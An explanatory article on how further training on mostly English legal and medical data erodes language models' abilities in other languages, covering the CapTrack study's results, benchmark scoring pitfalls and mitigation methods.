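# Loss of Multilingual Ability in Language Models after Post-Training

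## Post-training, and how a model can lose a language

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train in stages. During pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text, usually in many languages, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Post-training is all later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, favour some kinds of answer, reason at length, or work in a field such as law or medicine. Much of the post-training material is in English, and a model can improve at the new task but get worse in a language such as Hindi or Thai, while its English scores hold or rise. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in Llama and Qwen models that they had trained further on legal and medical text.

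Researchers call the damage forgetting, a term that covers any harmful change in what the starting model (the checkpoint at which a given round of post-training begins) could do or did by default. A model can lose a default but keep the ability. For example, it may now answer Hindi questions in English but still write good Hindi on request. A benchmark score often doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability or only the default.

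### Three ways to train a model further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest method. Developers collect prompts, attach to each a response worth copying, and train the model to reproduce the responses. When the prompts are instructions, the same procedure goes by the name instruction fine-tuning (IFT). For one example the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

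Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a response $T$ tokens long, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. $\theta$ is the network's weights, which training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network with those weights gives a token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in the given response, which lowers the total probability of the alternatives because probabilities sum to one.

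This formula has no term for the starting model. If the easiest way to fit thousands of English responses is to make English more likely in every context, the loss does not penalize this change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from pairs. Each prompt comes with a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The method first works out a gain $g$ for each of the two:

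$$g(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The new symbol $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The gain therefore records, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier a response has become since training began. The loss compares the two gains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\, g(y^+) - g(y^-) \,]\big)$$ The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. At the first step the two models are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. It falls as the better response gains on the worse one. Once a pair is in the right order by a good margin, it exerts little further pull, since the gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model still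 ranks it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The DPO loss comes from an older objective, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. DPO therefore ties the model to its starting point, though more loosely than the derivation may suggest, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' gains. Both responses can become less likely together without changing the loss.

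Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method, which means that the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. For each question the model samples a group of responses, 64 in that work, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives each a reward $r_i$. The method then turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of its group:

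$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four responses are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the model from its most recent version, which slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the model can move over many updates.

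A separate KL penalty, again with a coefficient $\beta$, penalizes the model's distance from the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as part of the standard implementation, and *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04. The penalty is still optional, since the version of the objective in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows any $\beta \geq 0$, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes it. The reference model can also change during training. An iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current model at the start of each round. We therefore can't tell from "trained with GRPO" alone whether anything kept the model near its starting point.

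Even a firm tie applies only to the prompts in the training set. DPO compares the two models on the responses in its dataset, and GRPO compares them on responses to its training questions. If all of these are in English, neither loss measures how the model's responses to Hindi prompts have changed. Any protection Hindi gets is indirect and comes from the weights having moved less.

Training in English does not always weaken a model's other languages. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO on questions from two English collections raised the model's score on a Chinese school-mathematics test from 73.2% to 79.6%. The model had already had supervised training on Chinese problems, which may partly explain the gain.

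### What one falling score can hide

Suppose a Hindi word problem has the answer 18, and a model that used to solve it now scores zero. The model may have lost the skill, so it writes fluent Hindi but misreads a quantity and answers 14. Or it may still solve the problem correctly but answer in English. Responding in a language other than the one the user used or asked for is called language confusion. Here the model fails at language adherence but can still do the arithmetic.

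A third possibility is that the answer is right and in Hindi, but in a form that the scoring program cannot match, such as the Devanagari numeral १८ where the program expects 18. Finally, the model may repeat a phrase until it reaches the length limit, without ever stating a number. Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, guarded against such loops by cutting a repeated ending down to one copy before they scored the text.

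The right repair depends on which of these has happened. Lost skill requires more training in the language. Explicitly asking for Hindi may be enough to fix language confusion, and a better scoring program fixes the format problem without changing the model. Telling the cases apart requires running a language detector over the outputs, counting the ones that hit the length limit, and reading a sample.

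### The tests and their arithmetic

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM). It has 250 problems from the English collection GSM8K, translated by hand into ten languages: Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Bengali and Swahili are low-resource languages, with little text in the pretraining data. Every answer is a whole number, so scoring looks simple.

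In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used scoring program that looks for the word "Answer" in the language of the question and takes the last number after it. The program treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it reads the French 2.000 (two thousand) as 2. They also found mistranslated questions, including a German version that asks how many girls are in the scouts where the English asks how many are not.

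Better number extraction and corrected questions raised GPT5's French score from 80.0 to 98.4 without any change to the model. About ten of those points came from French number formatting. Gemma 3 27B, also unchanged, went from 45.2 to 91.2 in Bengali, mainly because it had been writing Bengali numerals.

The two kinds of error affect measurements of forgetting differently. The model usually gets a mistranslated question wrong both before and after post-training, so the error largely cancels out. Errors from number formatting do not cancel out if post-training changes how the model writes numbers.

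How much language confusion lowers an MGSM score also depends on the scoring rules. On a Thai question, the scoring program that Peter and colleagues criticized gives no credit for an English solution ending in "Answer: 18", because the Thai word for "answer" is missing. Thede and colleagues accept either an "Answer:" line or a final number, so the same output can get full marks.

Recent models also score close to the maximum on MGSM. Peter and colleagues report average accuracies above 90% for them, compared with 55% for the large PaLM model when the test appeared. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) lists among MGSM's limitations its fixed questions and its small set of languages, which doesn't include Hindi, for example.

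Reading tests fill some of that gap. In MLQA and XQuAD, the model gets a passage and a question, and the answer is a continuous stretch of the passage. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues built *MLQA* (2019) by searching Wikipedia for sentences with nearly the same meaning in several languages. Crowd workers wrote questions about the English paragraphs, then professional translators translated the questions and marked the answers in the other languages' own articles. The test has more than 5,000 questions in each of English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. XQuAD, from *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), is smaller, and its passages are translated as well as its questions. It has 240 English paragraphs and 1,190 questions, all translated into ten other languages, including Hindi.

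Two measures are usual for these tests. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is the same as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or more precisely shared tokens, as *The Impact of Cross-Lingual Adjustment of Contextual Word Representations on Zero-Shot Transfer* (2022) applies it. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that the model produced, then

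$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The gap between the measures can be wide. *Improving Low-resource Reading Comprehension via Cross-lingual Transposition Rethinking* (2021) lists 70.6 F1 and 53.1 exact match for XLM-R, a multilingual model of that period, on the Hindi part of MLQA. People don't reach 100 either. Lewis and colleagues found an average F1 of 82 between three annotators who marked answers to the same English questions.

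One MLQA question asks for the names of the two halves of a university campus. The Hindi reference is उत्तरी परिसर और दक्षिणी परिसर, "North Campus and South Campus". A model that replies with only the first two Hindi words has $P = 1$ and $R = 2/5$, for an F1 of 57 out of 100. A model that gives the complete answer in English shares no word with the reference and scores zero on both measures, the same as a model that understood nothing. Against the Spanish reference, *Campus Norte y Campus Sur*, the same English answer would have an F1 of 40, because "campus" matches twice. The penalty for answering in the wrong language therefore depends on the alphabet and on which words the two languages happen to share.

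This wasn't a flaw when the tests were new, because systems then answered by selecting text from the passage, which was already in the right language. A chat model writes its own answer and can write it in English.

A loss can be reported in points or as a relative change, which is a percentage of the starting score. A fall from 60 to 48 and a fall from 90 to 78 are both 12 points, but as relative changes they are 20% and 13.3%. Thede and colleagues report relative changes, which lets them put accuracy, answer length and refusal rates on one scale. However, relative changes magnify losses from low starting scores. A fall from 10 to 8 is also 20%, yet on a test of 250 questions it amounts to five questions. A competence that starts low can therefore look more fragile than one that starts high, even when both lose the same number of points.

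### What earlier models had already shown

Before today's chat models, researchers had already found that fine-tuning in one language can damage others, first in translation models. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, trace the finding to Berard in 2021 and to later work on pretrained translation models, which almost entirely lost the ability to translate between language pairs missing from the new data. They also explain how a model can come to translate into the wrong language. If every German sentence in the training set comes with an English translation, the model learns to associate German input with English output, and it has to override that association when asked to translate into Czech.

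The same thing happened in summarization, where it is easier to inspect. Vu and colleagues trained mT5, a multilingual model from Google, to summarize how-to articles in English, then gave it articles in other languages. When they trained all the weights, the smallest version summarized Russian articles in Russian 0.0% of the time, and the largest did so 57.5% of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only a short prefix added to the input, the largest version's rate rose to 84.4%.

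Two of the authors, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, then read 50 summaries per method from the largest model. After full fine-tuning, many summaries mixed English and the other language within a sentence, but a bilingual reader could follow them. Once the stray English words were translated back, the Vietnamese summaries were about as good as those from the gentler method. In that small sample, the model could still summarize but often failed to stay in the right language. Replay, which added 1% unlabelled multilingual text to the training mix, made the models use the right language more often in every condition. It did not always improve the summaries, and with the prefix method they got worse in French and Vietnamese.

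*SUMTRA* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2024) examined whether the loss could be undone. The researchers trained mBART-50, another multilingual model, on English summaries and then had it summarize English articles in other languages. In Bengali, its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning to a reference summary, was 16.3, against 25.8 for a copy that had skipped the English training. After both trained on 1,000 Bengali examples, the English-trained model scored higher, at 62.6 against 60.5. The paper places the turning point at around 100 examples, but the English-trained model's Bengali score was still only 16.4 at that point, so the recovery in Bengali came later. The low initial score of the copy without English training also shows that much of the initial weakness came from not yet having learned to summarize into Bengali, rather than from forgetting.

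The evidence from Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, is less consistent. Liu and Niehues cite two translation studies from 2024. Richburg and Carpuat found that fine-tuning on some language pairs could improve translation for other pairs that were not in the data, but the Llama 2 models that Zan and colleagues fine-tuned did very badly on such pairs.

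## Seven models fine-tuned on legal and medical text

Most organizations that want a legal or medical assistant take a chat model that another company has released and train it further on text from their own field. Thede and colleagues, most of whom work at the information company Thomson Reuters, did this with seven models and measured what each had lost. Their legal data came from mixtures compiled for industrial use, so the experiment is close to commercial practice.

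### The models and their training

Three of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and have about 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-Next 80B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Two are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two are Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. All seven were already instruction-tuned, so the new training could damage both what they had learned in pretraining and what their developers had added afterwards.

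The researchers assembled an SFT set of 60,000 examples for each field, half of them from the field itself. The legal half covered case law, questions about documents, summaries and practical legal reasoning. The medical half came mainly from Medical Meadow, a public collection that includes curriculum flashcards, health questions and passages about cause and effect. The other 30,000 examples were the same for both fields and covered general knowledge, coding, reasoning, news and chat. They served as replay data to protect the models' general abilities.

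The DPO preference sets were larger, at 126,000 pairs, about 40% of them from the field. The paper describes all these data by task and source, not by language, so it is unclear how much of the text was not in English.

The researchers trained each model for one epoch, or one pass through its training set. The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, started at 0.000001 for SFT and was 0.0000002 for DPO. They kept both rates low to avoid large changes to models that had already been through post-training, and chose different rates so that the two methods would perform similarly in the target field. In a third setup, they ran SFT and then DPO.

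DPO used the starting model as the reference, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The settings also list an RPO $\alpha$ of 0.2. In widely used training software, this coefficient adds a small amount of SFT on the better response, which discourages both responses in a pair from becoming less likely.

### How CapTrack measures a loss

CapTrack, the test suite built for this study, sorts about 14,500 items from some 30 existing benchmarks into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and robustness. WILL covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. HOW covers how reliably it follows instructions, for example to use a given format, call a tool or cite a source.

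For their charts, the researchers sort relative changes from the starting model into five bands. A fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and more than 20% as catastrophic.

Multilingual robustness is part of CAN and is measured with two benchmarks. The first consists of 500 MGSM problems in the test's ten translated languages. The second consists of 500 MLQA reading questions in Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Vietnamese, each with its passage in the same language. Neither set includes English items, so stable English scores cannot hide a loss in other languages.

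The paper reports accuracy on both benchmarks. For MGSM, this means the final number matches the correct answer. The meaning is less clear for MLQA, because the paper defines accuracy for multiple choice, numbers and code but not for answers taken from a passage. It's therefore unclear how much credit a partly right answer gets, or a right answer in English.

CapTrack then averages the relative changes on the two benchmarks. If MGSM accuracy falls from 80 to 60 (a relative change of −25%) and MLQA accuracy falls from 70 to 63 (−10%), the combined figure is −17.5%. A reader can't tell from this figure alone whether arithmetic or reading declined more.

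The samples are large enough for the combined score but small for any single language. At 80% accuracy, 500 items give a standard error of about 1.8 points. MGSM has about 50 items per language here, so the standard error for each is nearly 6 points. A small change in Swahili, for example, could easily be due to chance.

### The losses in other languages

After SFT on the legal data, multilingual robustness fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama family, which is well into the catastrophic band. The paper averages these results over the sizes within a family, so at least one of the two Llama models lost that much. A loss of that size would take a model from 80% accuracy to about 56%. After DPO the loss was about 9%, which would take a model from 80% to about 73%.

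The Qwen models lost multilingual ability too, but the Gemma models were largely unaffected. After the same SFT, Gemma's score for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3%, compared with 4.3% for Llama, so Gemma was not simply harder to change. Thede and colleagues suspect that the families differ because their developers used different training data, but the developers have not published enough about that data to test this. Model size had no consistent effect on the loss of multilingual ability.

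After post-training on legal data, Qwen3-Next 80B's multilingual score was 16.4% lower. Its scores were 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. A developer who ran only those two tests could easily have missed the multilingual loss.

The model did not become noticeably better at law in exchange. On LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, Thede and colleagues found these relative changes from the starting models:

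| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | −0.69% | +0.09% | −0.79% |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.23% | −0.03% | +1.44% |
| Qwen3 4B | +3.21% | +5.80% | +7.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | +4.93% | +3.98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.55% | +15.35% | +18.94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.51% | +0.64% | +1.32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.18% | +3.16% | +1.18% |

None of the three arrangements changed Qwen3-Next 80B's LegalBench score by even 1%, and SFT left Llama 3.3 70B's score unchanged. The large losses in other languages did not come with large gains in law, at least as measured by LegalBench. The researchers note that a public benchmark may capture only part of what the training was meant to teach.

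CapTrack classes multilingual robustness as an ability, but its two benchmarks don't show whether the models lost skill in a language or only the habit of using the right one, since language confusion can also lower scores. The models followed IFEval's instructions to reply in a particular language about as well as before, so they could apparently still write in another language when asked. However, IFEval checks only which language the reply is in, so the models may still have become worse at reading or reasoning in that language.

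### SFT, DPO and GRPO compared

SFT did more damage than DPO in both fields, but in the main runs it also had a learning rate five times higher and about half as many examples. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of legal and general material, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). Averaged over all the capabilities in CapTrack, SFT reduced performance by up to about 12.7% and DPO by less than 3%.

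This comparison gives no separate figure for other languages, but in the main runs their losses followed the same order, up to 29.4% after SFT and about 9% after DPO.

Five of the seven models gained more on LegalBench from DPO than from SFT, which counts against the idea that DPO preserved more only because it taught less. However, DPO had more data in those runs. When DPO followed SFT, it also restored part of what the models had lost during SFT, most clearly in default behaviours such as how fully a model answers. The researchers caution that a recovered score may reflect a superficial fix, such as padding an answer.

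They also ran a small test of GRPO on Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using about 41,000 legal examples and a reward model built for legal text. The average loss was about 4%, similar to DPO's. Llama's losses were larger in following instructions and keeping to a required format. The paper reports these results only for CAN, WILL and HOW as wholes, so they don't show what happened to other languages. GRPO can harm performance in other languages. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that lowered the score on XQuAD-Indic, a reading test in Indian languages, by 19.32 F1 points.

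### Why a reference model should limit the drift

Thede and colleagues attribute the milder effects of DPO and GRPO to the reference model.

SFT raises the score of each token in the response in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. The increase is seven times as large at $p = 0.3$ as at $p = 0.9$. The SFT loss doesn't include the starting model, so training keeps raising these scores until the response's wording is likely, even if the starting model would hardly ever have produced it.

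In DPO, the push on a pair of responses is proportional to

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta \, [\, g(y^+) - g(y^-) \,]\big)$$

where $g$ is the same gain as in the DPO loss, so $w$ starts at 0.5. Suppose that the better response has 200 tokens and each becomes about 10% more likely, while the worse response stays as it was. The difference in gains is then about 20. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.1, $w$ drops to 0.12, so three quarters of the push has gone after a fairly modest change. A larger $\beta$ makes it fade sooner.

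This explanation fits DPO better than GRPO. GRPO also differs from SFT in that it trains on responses the model has just generated, called on-policy data. Two 2025 papers tried to find out which of these features prevents forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then tested older abilities such as common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and coding. As the SFT models improved on the new task, they lost much of their older ability, while the GRPO models kept nearly all of it. The GRPO runs did not use a KL penalty, which would have explicitly discouraged drift from the starting model.

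Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that on-policy training favours solutions close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its usual style 40% of the time, correctly in an unusual style 10% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. Discarding the wrong solutions and rescaling the rest gives 80% in the usual style and 20% in the unusual one. They prove that this is the smallest change, in KL divergence from the original model, that makes every answer correct. In this example the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

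An SFT dataset written entirely in the unusual style would instead push the model towards using that style 100% of the time. Every answer would still be correct, but the divergence would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper also proves that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest solution the model can represent.

The distance predicted forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. In the language models it explained 71%. The researchers also trained the small network with SFT on labels calculated to be as close as possible to its original behaviour, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The distance between the training target and the model's earlier behaviour therefore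 seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

One of their comparisons supports using a reference model in DPO. SimPO learns from pairs of responses, as DPO does, but has no reference model. In the chemistry task, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so comparing two responses is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. However, the experiment did not include DPO, so it doesn't show that adding a reference model would have prevented it.

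Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated the effect of the KL penalty from that of on-policy data more directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, SFT raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the others by 38.5. GRPO raised the task score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the others. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT raised the task score by 9.4 points and lowered the average on the others by 14.6, while GRPO raised the task score by 8.4 and lowered the average by 0.2.

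Removing the KL penalty from GRPO barely changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Changing the training data had a much larger effect. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote a new set at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

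A simulation in the same paper suggests why. Chen and colleagues represented a model's old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. An SFT-like objective took probability away from the old curve to cover the new target, which reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. An objective like reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost in place. When a single curve represented both, the SFT-like objective caused slightly less forgetting than the other. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model keeping old and new behaviour somewhat separate, which a large language model plausibly does.

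The two papers disagree about how general the link between KL divergence and forgetting is. Chen and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments. But both papers attribute GRPO's mild forgetting to on-policy data, which weakens Thede and colleagues' explanation of their own GRPO result. Their explanation of DPO is stronger, because DPO learned from a fixed collection of pairs. On-policy data therefore can't account for its smaller losses, and the reference model is still the most likely cause.

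Neither paper included a multilingual benchmark, and both used training data very different from the legal and medical sets. It is therefore unknown whether a small divergence on English training prompts also predicts a small loss of ability in Thai or Hindi.

### Attempts to prevent the losses

Thede and colleagues tested several remedies on the medium-sized models (Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B). To test whether specialized text caused the forgetting, they replaced the legal data with an equally large sample from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preference pairs. The models forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning but handled rephrased questions better. Neither source of data was consistently safer, so training on general text can apparently cause this kind of damage too.

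Replay also had mixed results. The researchers compared training on the legal mixtures with and without the general examples. Including them reduced forgetting in some capabilities but increased it in others, especially default behaviours and instruction following.

This is only weak evidence about whether replay protects other languages, because the general examples covered subjects such as coding and news, and the paper does not describe any as multilingual. Vu and colleagues replayed multilingual text, which kept their summarizers in the right language more often. A fair test for the legal models would add multilingual text to the replay and then measure performance in each language.

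Model merging works on the weights after training. In its simplest form it takes a weighted average of the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights, $\theta_1$ is the weights after SFT, and $w$ ranges from 0, which gives the starting model, to 1, which gives the fully trained one. The main experiments used a variant called TIES, which first discards all but the largest weight changes. The study kept the largest tenth.

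For each value of $w$, Thede and colleagues measured the merged model's average legal performance and its average retention of earlier capabilities. Moving the merged model closer to the starting model reduced forgetting almost evenly across capabilities but also lowered legal performance. They found the same trade-off with other merging formulas on Llama 3.1 8B. Applying DPO after merging recovered some of the legal performance and kept part of the protection against forgetting, but did not remove the trade-off.

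*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* similarly found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting across several kinds of post-training. It used a finer measure, counting the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards separately from those that changed the other way. If a model loses 20 correct answers and gains 20, its accuracy stays the same, but this method counts 20 forgotten answers.

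Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the training itself. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two much narrower matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

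Developers often expect this restriction to protect earlier abilities, and to some extent it did. At lower ranks, the models kept more of their earlier abilities but learned less law. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 had the same effect as raising the rank, at all three ranks tested (8, 16 and 32). LoRA therefore gives developers another way to control how much a model changes, but doesn't let them choose which abilities change.

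The paper evaluates both merging and LoRA mainly by average forgetting and gives no multilingual figure for either. Merging protected the capabilities almost evenly, so it probably helped preserve other languages too, but the size of that benefit is unknown. An average across more than a dozen capabilities can also hide a large remaining loss in one of them.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) illustrates that last problem. Training Llama 3.1 8B to translate between English and Spanish lowered its average score on general tests from 66.8 to 55.8. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, preserved general ability best. Merging models and mixing in other data gave moderate protection. None of these methods preserved the models' ability to follow instructions about how to translate.

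The same study also tested methods that anchor training to a model's outputs. These methods scored within two points of ordinary SFT on the general average, so some kinds of anchor may not work as well as the reference model in DPO seems to.

More recent work at Thomson Reuters suggests that large multilingual losses are avoidable. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to legal, tax and news work through further pretraining, DPO and reinforcement learning. They combined replay with limits on how far the model could change, and used CapTrack to check for forgetting at every stage. The model's multilingual score rose from 77.6 to 78.4. The score of a smaller model, based on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, fell from 73.1 to 71.9.

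The team also trained a version of the same large Qwen model, Snowdon-1.0-Large, to follow different values. Its multilingual score fell 3.4 points to 74.2, even though its average over all the benchmarks rose slightly, from 73.0 to 73.6. Thomson did better, but the team used several safeguards together, so it is unclear which one protected the other languages. The team also chose its training methods while watching scores on MGSM and MLQA, both of which were part of the final multilingual test.

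## Is multilingual ability the most fragile? A check of the legal and medical results

Thede and colleagues call robustness the most vulnerable part of what a model can do when prompted well, and they found the worst damage to it in multilingual tasks. Llama's multilingual loss was up to 29.4%. They do not claim that multilingual ability suffers most whenever developers train a model further, and they found larger changes in default behaviour, such as the length of a model's answers.

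### The ranking in each family

The table gives relative changes after SFT on the legal data. It uses a word where the researchers described a change without giving a number.

| Capability or default | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Reasoning | −8.2% | lower | stable |
| Robustness to a shift in subject | −6.3% | −1.9% | not given |
| Multilingual robustness | −29.4% | little change | lower |
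| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | slightly lower |
| Attempting underspecified requests | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
| Completeness of answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

In Llama, multilingual robustness fell far more than any other competence. The next largest drop was 16.6%, in consistency over several turns. But Llama's use of formatting and the length of its answers fell even more, so multilingual ability did not have the largest drop of everything CapTrack measures.

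Those larger changes aren't necessarily losses. Thede and colleagues note that shorter, plainer answers may suit some professional uses. The formatting score tracks how often a model uses bullets, tables and emojis, some of which a lawyer may not need.

Gemma's −54.9% is also hard to interpret. For that test, the researchers took long prompts with a question at the end, cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question, and counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. Gemma refused much more often after SFT, which could be unhelpful or just cautious, whereas giving more wrong answers to arithmetic problems in Bengali is clearly a decline. If "fragile" means likely to get worse, and not merely likely to change, the case for ranking Llama's multilingual ability as the most fragile is stronger than the table suggests.

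The claim that multilingual ability is the most fragile fails for Gemma, which lost far more in knowledge and skills. It fits Qwen better, because most of Qwen's other scores changed little. Qwen3-Next 80B's multilingual loss of 16.4% is more than twice the Qwen family's average loss in formatting, although this compares one model with an average over three.

The losses ranked differently after DPO. The multilingual loss, about 9%, is the largest DPO loss that Thede and colleagues quantify in their discussion, even with default behaviour included. Llama's reasoning fell by 1.2% and Qwen's use of tools by 5.3%. Answers became at most 6.7% shorter, and Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. The margin is much smaller than after SFT, though.

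All these figures come from the legal experiment. The researchers report that the medical models followed the same broad trends, but they show this in charts and don't discuss a multilingual figure for medicine.

### Are the gaps larger than chance?

A test score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For $n$ questions and accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

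This gives the 1.8 points already mentioned for 500 questions at 80% accuracy, but a loss involves two scores, each with its own error. If a model falls from 80% to 56.5%, a relative change of about −29.4%, the second score has a standard error of 2.2 points. Treating the two as independent gives the difference a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The fall of 23.5 points is more than eight times the standard error, so the choice of questions can't plausibly explain it. A 9% loss from the same starting score is 7.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. That is still fairly clear on one benchmark, and averaging over two benchmarks and several models should make it clearer.

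Results for single languages are less certain because each language has only about 50 MGSM problems. If accuracy in one language fell from 80% to 56.5%, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. A drop that large would probably still be detectable in Bengali alone, but a drop of 7.2 points would not.

Comparing two languages is harder still, because each loss has its own error. The standard error of the difference between two losses is about 13 points, so Swahili's score would have to fall roughly 25 points more than French's to be convincing. MLQA's larger sample, about 83 questions per language, reduces the error only a little. CapTrack therefore can't show whether scores fell more in low-resource languages than in the others.

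Llama's second-worst competence, consistency over several turns, also has a less precise score. Its two tests contain 80 and 155 items, which gives standard errors of about 4.5 and 3.2 points at 80% accuracy. A language model grades the answers, which is another possible source of error. Thede and colleagues repeated their model-graded measurements with several grading models, and the relative changes typically varied by only 1.1 percentage points. The number of items is therefore a bigger concern than the choice of grading model.

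None of these calculations accounts for variation in training. The researchers trained each configuration once, with a fixed random seed, and another seed can produce a somewhat different model. They repeated each evaluation with three seeds, but the models always output the most probable next token, so the repeats are little evidence of what a second training run would have produced. Chance in training is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since losses appeared in both Llama and Qwen. The exact size of Llama's loss is less certain, because the study includes only two Llama models.

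### What else could produce the ranking

Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring relative change makes models with high starting scores look more stable. Suppose Llama started at 60% and Gemma at 95%, and both lost about 17.6 points. Llama's relative loss would be 29.4% and Gemma's 18.6%. A high starting score can make a loss look smaller, but it can't make one as large as Llama's look like almost no change, so Gemma's stability needs another explanation.

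The same problem affects comparisons between capabilities. CapTrack reports its family results as changes without the starting scores, so ranking the losses in points might produce a different order.

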